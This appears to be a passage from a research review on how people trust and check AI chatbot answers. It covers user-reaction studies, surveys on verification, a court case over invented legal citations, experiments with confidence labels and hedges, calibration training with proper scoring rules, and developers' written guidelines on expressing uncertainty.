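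Invented links are easier to catch, because a user who clicks on one will see that it doesn't work. In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. It is unclear how many users click. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a 2026 survey in which 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to original sources. The share among chatbot users could be much higher, since only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week.

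### What users write next

Audits show what chatbots tell people, but not how people react. Biswas and Lin studied reactions in 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some pairs came from conversations that users had shared publicly, and others from people who had agreed to let researchers record their use of ChatGPT.

A language model labelled each user reply. A reply was "accepting" if the user carried on without questioning the answer, "checking" if they asked for evidence or confirmation (such as "Are you sure?"), and "challenging" if they called the answer wrong or offered a correction. About a quarter of the replies did not respond to a checkable claim. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644. A human reviewer agreed with 81% of the sampled "accepting" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels.

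The table shows how features of an answer were related to these replies, after adjustment for factors such as opening topic, answer length and model. A ratio of 1 means no relationship.

| Feature of the answer | Checking rather than accepting (95% interval) | Challenging rather than accepting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.04 (1.01–1.07) |
| Confidence | 0.96 (0.84–1.11) | 1.08 (1.05–1.11) |
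| Appeal to authority | 1.18 (1.04–1.35) | 1.07 (1.04–1.10) |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 (1.33–1.64) | 1.67 (1.51–1.84) |
| Refusal | 1.83 (1.59–2.10) | 2.09 (1.82–2.39) |

If 15 users checked an unhedged answer for every 100 who accepted it, a ratio of 1.10 would mean that 16.5 checked a hedged answer for every 100 who accepted it. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is very small. The theory also predicts that people check less when the wording is emphatically confident, but the estimate of 0.96 could easily be due to chance. Users challenged confident answers slightly more often, perhaps because a firm claim is easier to disagree with.

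Nearly every feature in the table was associated with more questioning, even appeals to authority, which ought to make an answer more convincing. In a coarser analysis, answers with web addresses also drew more checking (1.73) and more challenging (1.86). Users who already have doubts may ask for sources, get a link and keep arguing; the links themselves are unlikely to make people suspicious. The adjustment for topic can't remove the effect of these existing doubts, because it only sorts conversations into seven broad categories based on the first message. Similarly, the small ratios for uncertainty could arise because chatbots hedge more on subjects that people tend to argue about.

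In conversations that began with a request for technical help, by contrast, hedged answers drew more checking (1.08) and less challenging (0.86). Biswas and Lin rightly describe this as uncertainty favouring checking over challenging, though most of the shift came from the drop in challenges. They estimate that hedging was associated with 1.3 percentage points more checking and 2.9 points less challenging, so users questioned hedged technical answers slightly less often overall. Perhaps programmers see less point in correcting a suggestion that the chatbot has called uncertain. They may also just try the code and report what happened.

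The wording of an answer poorly predicted what the user would do next. A statistical model given only the answer's features predicted the type of reply with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A model given the opening topic, the kind of request and how far the conversation had gone reached 0.59, and adding the answer's features raised that only to 0.60.

Users challenged answers more often in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. After a user challenged one answer, there was a 35% chance that the next message was also a challenge, compared with 10% after an acceptance. Most of this 25-point gap reflects differences between conversations, rather than the spread of distrust from one mistake to the next answer seen in the betting game. When the researchers shuffled the order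 of messages within each conversation, about 18 points of the gap remained, so the order of events can explain at most about six.

### What the records leave out

Nobody marked the chatbots' answers as right or wrong, so the records can't show whether users questioned the wrong ones. How often users questioned a model also seems to be a poor sign of how often it was wrong. In the ChatGPT recordings, users questioned 20.1% of answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% from a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, which was almost certainly more accurate. People may have brought harder questions to the newer model, or become more demanding.

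The records also omit anything users did outside the chat. A user who looks up an answer, finds that it is right and continues the conversation counts as accepting it. A user who acts on a wrong answer and never writes back isn't in the data at all, and neither is one who distrusts a right answer and closes the window. These last two may be the most important cases of over-reliance and under-reliance.

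Even the measured features of the answers are uncertain. Biswas and Lin identified expressions of uncertainty by searching for set phrases, and a check of about 20 flagged answers put the detector's precision at 0.72. If the other 28% of flagged answers expressed no uncertainty, and the detector missed no hedges, the true ratio for checking would be about 1.14 instead of 1.10. It would be higher if the detector missed many hedges.

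Saved conversations can also omit links that users saw. Only 0.5% of the saved Perplexity answers contained a written-out web address, yet the broadcasters received as many as 19 links with a single Perplexity answer. The wide gap between how often answers appealed to authority and how often they included web addresses was therefore probably smaller on users' screens than in the records.

### How people describe their own checking

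Researchers can learn what people do outside the chat by asking them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) used an online survey to ask 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, open questions about their experience of ChatGPT's false but plausible answers. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% said they verified it selectively and 11% said they never did.

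These figures are probably too high for users in general. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. Ryser and colleagues cite another survey in which only 27% of users in Germany said they verified AI-generated content. Some participants also said they always checked, then admitted that they relied on the chatbot's summaries without question.

Participants' descriptions of how they decide what to check are more useful than the percentages. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." This saves time, but it misses the fluent, confident mistakes that most need checking. Another didn't check because they trusted that the information came "from valid Google sources". About two-thirds of users said they had received a false answer, and 14% weren't sure. Those who felt certain they had never received one may not have noticed it.

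Many people said they checked more when a mistake would matter. One trusted the chatbot completely if an error was acceptable, but only 70–80% if the answer had to be correct. These figures make sense as a description of how willing the person was to rely on an answer, but not of how likely the answer was to be true, which doesn't depend on the stakes. Someone can reasonably accept a 30% chance of error when choosing a film but not when choosing a medicine.

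Among participants, 49% said that knowing about false answers had not changed their trust, 20% said it had lowered their trust slightly, and 31% said it had lowered it a lot. At least two lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a false answer. One said they now felt insecure about every answer they had ever received. That may be an overreaction, since a single example doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Another participant had gone back to ordinary web searches. Because the survey has no record of how accurate the chatbots' answers were, it can't show whether these people trusted chatbots too much before or trust them too little now.

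### One court case

In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin cite, lawyers gave a federal court in New York judicial decisions that an AI system had invented, and the court sanctioned the lawyers in June 2023. The case shows that over-reliance can have serious consequences and happens outside experiments, even among professionals who could have looked the decisions up.

We cannot tell from the case whether the AI's confident wording caused the mistake, because we don't know what the lawyers would have done if the invented decisions had come with a warning. They might have checked, or been too hurried or too unfamiliar with the technology to heed the warning. Their account could help, but people facing sanctions have a reason to blame the tool. The form of the answer may also have mattered more than its tone, because a case name with a court and a date looks as if someone has already looked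 it up.

One case also can't show how often such mistakes happen. Lawyers who check a chatbot's citations and delete the false ones don't appear in court reports, and neither do those who throw out a real, helpful precedent because a chatbot suggested it. Legal cases can therefore provide many examples of over-reliance and hardly any of under-reliance, even if both are common.

### Why the laboratory effects are larger

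We can put some of the experiments on roughly the same scale as the conversation records by comparing the odds that people checked hedged and plain answers. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people chose to look up about 90% of hedged answers and just over 10% of plain ones, so the odds were about 80 times as high for hedged answers. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones, so the odds were about 1.7 times as high. The ratio in the conversation records was 1.10.

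Much of the drop from 80 to 1.7 probably comes from the effort of checking. Participants in the capital-city experiment only had to say they would look the answer up, and saw little except the opening phrase. Those in the medical experiment had to do the search, and had a full answer to read.

The further drop to 1.10 may reflect a difference in what the researchers counted. In the medical experiment, people who doubted an answer could turn to other websites, which seems a better way to check than asking the chatbot whether it is sure. If users at home do the same, many of them will appear in the records as accepting the answer, or not appear at all. A hedge could then affect checking substantially even though the ratio is close to 1.

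The hedges also differed. Experimenters usually attached "I'm not sure" to the answer that people had to judge, while the detector counted a "may be" anywhere in a reply that could run to several paragraphs. Many such hedges concern side issues, and users may not notice them. They were also very common in some products, such as Grok, where the detector found uncertainty in 62% of answers. A hedge that appears in most answers gives users little help in choosing which ones to check.

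## Trials of remedies

If mismatched signals of certainty lead people to misjudge when to trust AI, better signals should help, and signals that separate right answers from wrong ones should help more than blanket caution. A remedy has to make the signals more accurate and improve the decisions people make with them. Most trials have tested only one of these effects.

### General warnings

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning has more effect in conversations about health. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the standard line. The other four first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models, with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some of these groups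 read about general risks and others about risks specific to health, and two of the four also read how language models produce text. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations.

People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information (2.73 on a five-point scale) than the group with the standard line (3.13). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect.

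The study can't show whether this made anyone's reliance more accurate, because participants never had to accept or reject an answer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues call the warnings a corrective for miscalibrated trust, partly because people who knew little about language models lowered their trust towards the level of those who knew more. But the study measured knowledge with a two-question quiz, and someone can know what a language model is without knowing how often it is right about arthritis. The cards also showed only bad answers, and one participant complained that the AI in the examples was much worse than any they had used.

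In the earlier example, an accurate general warning would have the same effect on the novice and the expert as learning from experience that "sure" means 70%. The expert would go back to her own answers, and the novice would keep adopting the AI's. A stronger warning that lowered their estimate to 55% would make the novice abandon the AI too, reducing her accuracy from 70% to 60%, and neither warning would help them identify which answers to doubt.

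Participants seem to have noticed this limitation. Many wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The researchers had predicted that the cards would raise participants' confidence in deciding when to use AI, but there was no clear difference between the average with the cards (3.85) and without them (3.97). The cards may still have helped, since people who had been too sure of their own judgement should become less sure. Only people who did well on the quiz became more confident after reading the cards.

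The warnings made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with managing a condition, but people still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship. A warning may therefore help people decide which subjects to bring to a chatbot, even if it can't help them decide which of its answers to trust. It is unknown whether the people warned chose their subjects well.

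### What people think "confidence" means

Unlike a general warning, a confidence label on each answer could help people judge which answers to trust, provided they understand the label. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *When Should I Trust This?* using interviews, a survey and an experiment.

In one interview study, eight Americans aged 16 to 29 saw mock-ups of a medical chatbot conversation that included labels such as "high confidence" or "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

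These readings call for different behaviour. If an answer contains ten claims and "85%" is the chance that the whole answer is right, the reader will usually find no mistakes. If it is the share of claims that are right, she should expect one or two mistakes every time. If it means that the AI has checked everything, she has nothing left to check. So even a perfectly calibrated number can mislead her if she misreads what it measures. Eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is, but they do show that people can interpret the same percentage differently.

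The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least once a month. Almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, most often by looking for more information online or reviewing the AI's sources. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common methods. Only 14 people said they always verified answers, compared with 38% in the survey by Ryser and colleagues. The two surveys asked different questions, and this one asked about seven specific ways of checking, which may have made people less likely to say they always verified. 79% said it would be important to know that a chatbot was not confident when using it for health, and 42% said the same for role-playing and games.

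In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one short conversation about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a right or wrong answer with no indicator. The others each saw a right or wrong answer with a confidence label, a more prominent label in a bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

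People rated answers with high-confidence indicators as slightly more accurate than those with low-confidence ones, at 3.77 compared with 3.62 on a five-point scale. They rated right answers above wrong ones by the same margin, 3.77 to 3.62, even though one wrong answer told them to water a snake plant every day. Reliable labels would have helped them spot mistakes, but the researchers gave both right and wrong answers a mix of high- and low-confidence labels, so these labels could not help.

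The type of indicator also made little difference. People initially trusted the chatbot slightly more with a plain label than with a percentage, and their ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no indicator. But these comparisons combine high and low confidence. If "high" labels raised trust and "low" labels lowered it equally, labels would appear to have no effect. The 0.15-point difference between high and low is therefore a better measure of the indicators' influence.

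After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge a chatbot by its accuracy. That is sensible, because once you know an answer is wrong, you learn nothing more about it from the stated confidence. Confidence should still affect how you judge the chatbot, since a mistake made at 30% confidence is more forgivable than one made at 85%. We can't tell whether participants saw it this way from the comparison between indicator types, because it again combines the two confidence levels.

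In a separate analysis, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. High confidence had generally received better ratings at first, so some of the extra loss may just be that advantage fading. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers might make indicators conservative, partly because high confidence in a wrong answer reduced trust more than low confidence in a right one. That comparison mostly shows that people dislike wrong answers. A conservative indicator would also lead people to reject more right answers, which the experiment could not detect because participants made no decisions.

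These effects were small, whereas people responded strongly to "sure" and "not sure" in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. This may be because each person here saw only one label and had nothing to compare it with. People also had little reason to study the label, since nothing depended on it.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

One interview participant suggested highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer instead of giving the whole answer one score. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested this idea with 192 people in four groups of 48. They answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four. They could also follow its links or search the web.

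One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar with a percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each part. The fourth saw the text with words shaded in red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
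|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | no clear change | no clear change |

Word-level uncertainty marks made people agree with the AI more, although designers presumably intend such marks to make readers more cautious. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so the marks seem to have raised trust without improving judgement. Perhaps readers took the many words without red shading as endorsed. A word's probability is also a poor guide to its truth, because a model may split probability between two equally good synonyms and assign a high probability to a familiar falsehood.

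Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues that had a different result. Highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

The diagrams of steps reduced outside checking, but they may mainly have reduced checking of answers that were right. People who saw the diagrams searched the web on about 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The group without uncertainty information searched on 34% of questions overall, with no clear difference between right and wrong answers. This interpretation is tentative because there were only four questions of each kind. The reduced checking did not make people more accurate.

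None of the displays clearly changed accuracy. The questions were so hard that even diligent checking often failed, and one participant who described checking carefully was right only half the time. The study also can't show that granularity caused the differences, because the bar, the diagram and the shaded text differed in more than their level of detail. For example, the diagram added arguments that readers of the other displays didn't see in that form.

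### Hedges guided by the model's own doubt

Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot that says "not sure" only when its own confidence is low, and found that readers would judge its answers more accurately. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such hedges on people. Their results depend heavily on how well the model's low confidence predicts its mistakes.

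The task was a two-player puzzle. A human, who could see the target pattern but not the available pieces, described each piece to GPT-4.1, which chose one of 24 pieces and placed it. If the human asked for "the pink piece" and there were two, the AI could pick the wrong one. In the study, 210 people in the United Kingdom watched recordings of these games and judged from the AI's message whether it had chosen correctly. They then said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. The AI was right on about 36% of the moves.

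Each participant saw one of five versions. The first used the AI's original messages, which often repeated the human's vague description. The second added an accurate description of the piece the AI had placed. In the third, researchers who knew the right answers also added hedges to about half of the wrong moves. The fourth put the hedges where the model had been uncertain. The fifth used the original messages but showed participants the board.

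The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the acceptance rates. It counts accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one as a good decision.

| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With description and perfectly targeted hedges | 74% | 36% | 67% |
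| With description and the model's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message, board visible | 65% | 30% | 68% |

The perfectly targeted hedges had the effect that the theory predicts for a signal that better distinguishes right moves from wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong moves that carried a hedge fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of right moves did not clearly fall. People who saw these hedges made about as many good decisions as those who could see the board. No real chatbot could use this method, though, because it requires knowing which moves are wrong.

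For the realistic version, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to assign probabilities to the available pieces and added a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely enough. The threshold was a spread slightly narrower than an even split among four pieces. People accepted 41% of the wrong moves that carried a hedge, compared with 57% when the same moves had none. For right moves that carried a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

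The second fall is striking, but it is based on only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues report it without a significance test. The roughly 18-point fall in acceptance of right moves overall could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and so could the 16-point fall for the hedged wrong moves (p = 0.22). The trial doesn't establish that the model's own hedges did harm, but it does show that they were clearly worse than the perfectly targeted hedges at helping people tell right moves from wrong ones.

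A calculation from the same figures suggests why the hedges didn't help. If a hedge lowers acceptance by 16 points when the move is wrong and by 37 when it is right, hedging improves decisions on average only if at least 70% of hedged moves are wrong. In this trial 69% were, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Hedges placed at random would have been nearly as well targeted, because 64% of all the moves were wrong.

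The model's stated belief had looked much more promising when judged by calibration. Across 554 moves from the full set of games, the probabilities of the model's chosen pieces averaged 97%, although it was right only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked for its belief instead, the average fell to 55%, and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15. This almost eliminated the overconfidence, but it hardly changed how well the scores separated right choices from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.64 before and 0.65 after. On the moves used in the human study, the AUC for the stated belief was 0.5, no better than chance, so people could not have used it to decide which moves to question.

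In a further test, the researchers put similar pieces on the board. The models made many more mistakes but became only slightly more uncertain. Their belief often moved to a single lookalike instead of spreading over all the similar pieces. This is one source of the problem, since no threshold can catch a mistake that the model makes with the same confidence as a right answer.

A simpler remedy may be the accurate description alone, which reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making the AI sound less confident. People could compare the description with what the human had asked for and notice the mistake themselves. This fits the idea that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier, though ordinary chatbot answers rarely allow such a simple comparison.

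An AI can also ask for clarification before answering. In replays of the puzzle turns with images of the pieces, GPT-5 did so on 17% of turns, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5 and 4% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the original AI had chosen wrongly. Clarifying questions suit unclear requests better than gaps in the AI's knowledge, since someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania can't help the AI work it out.

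### Choosing what to check in a long answer

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and few people will check them all. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of an answer, explains why each one may be wrong and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used both displays. With each, they could make five checks on a long answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate. On average, they used 1.75 of the five checks on statements that contained no error with the simpler display, and 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished sooner with U-Lens, in 22 minutes compared with 29. They judged whether the checked statements were right with 72.5% accuracy using U-Lens and 62.5% using the simpler display, a difference that could be due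 to chance.

The labels and much of the ranking came from the same confidence estimates, so organising a signal better seems to help people direct their effort. The advantage may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose answers with a moderate number of errors, which gave the tool plenty to find. They also used similar automatic fact-checking to develop the ranking and to identify the errors, although one of them verified the errors by hand. They did not report whether the teammate would have received a text with fewer mistakes.

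### Improving the signal itself

The trials above tested how people react to different signals. Other researchers have tried to make models express confidence better, but they have mostly evaluated the models' answers without asking anyone to act on them.

The simplest method is to change the model's instructions. In MetaFaith, Liu, Yona and colleagues use one language model to write instructions telling another to reflect on how confident it is and to express that confidence as a natural part of its answer. The instructions draw on human metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A developer can add them to any chatbot without retraining it, and the same instructions work across subjects.

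In tests on 14 models and ten datasets, MetaFaith improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Most models scored about 0.5 without special instructions, and a gain of that size would raise them to about 0.8. Even this best case is only a little above the 0.75 that a model could get by hedging every claim to the same moderate degree. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers in 83% of comparisons. That is encouraging, given earlier signs that raters prefer text without hedges, but it doesn't show that the answers help people make better decisions.

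Liu, Yona and colleagues also found that leading methods for matching confidence to accuracy did little for faithfulness and sometimes reduced it, so developers who improve one kind of match can't assume they have improved the other.

Training can change the signal more deeply. The central idea is to reward a model with a proper scoring rule, a rule under which it does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one example. If the true chance is p and the model states q, its average penalty is

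$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

Changing the model's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. The table shows the average penalty for a model with a 70% chance of being right. The right-hand column uses a rule that penalises the gap between confidence and outcome instead of its square.

| Stated confidence | Squared gap | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
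| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the penalty is the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and that score, stating 70% earns the lowest average penalty. The plain gap, which looks just as reasonable, rewards the model for claiming to be certain. A small change in the rule can thus produce the overconfidence that the developer wanted to remove.

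The Brier score also rewards discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% gets an average penalty of 0.24. If it could identify half of its answers as 90% likely to be right and the other half as 30% likely, its penalty would fall to 0.15 with the same accuracy. The score rewards finding such differences, but it can't supply the knowledge needed to find them.

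When Damani and colleagues added this score to the reward, their models became better calibrated without losing accuracy, which is good evidence that the method improves the confidence that models state. But the reward applies to a number that the model gives after its answer, so a model could learn to state an accurate 60% and still write the answer in an authoritative tone. Readers who see only the text would gain nothing, and those who see the number may interpret it in any of the ways people did in the interviews.

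Li and colleagues told participants that an AI's confidence scores were too high or too low, and found that people may not use a signal well even when they know how it is wrong. If the signal itself is made more accurate, readers have less to correct, but none of these studies shows that people then make better decisions.

### Developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both documents cover expressions of uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

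This order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.4 points from a confident answer and 0.2 from a hedged one. It should answer confidently whenever its chance is above 50% and decline whenever it is below, so it should never hedge. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of 2, hedging becomes the best choice between 50% and 75%. How bad a developer considers a confident mistake therefore matters more than the ranking.

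Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a goal closer to faithful calibration: Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also counts unnecessary warnings and caveats as a fault. This guidance covers both overconfidence and underconfidence, whereas a rule that only discouraged overconfidence could produce a chatbot that hedges everything.

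Such rules describe an aim that models may not achieve. Claude Opus 4.6, released about two weeks after the constitution, was underconfident in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. That doesn't prove it broke the rule, because the test compared its stated confidence with its accuracy, while the rule concerns whether its words match its own confidence. A user deciding whether to accept an answer would still have seen less confidence than the model's accuracy justified.
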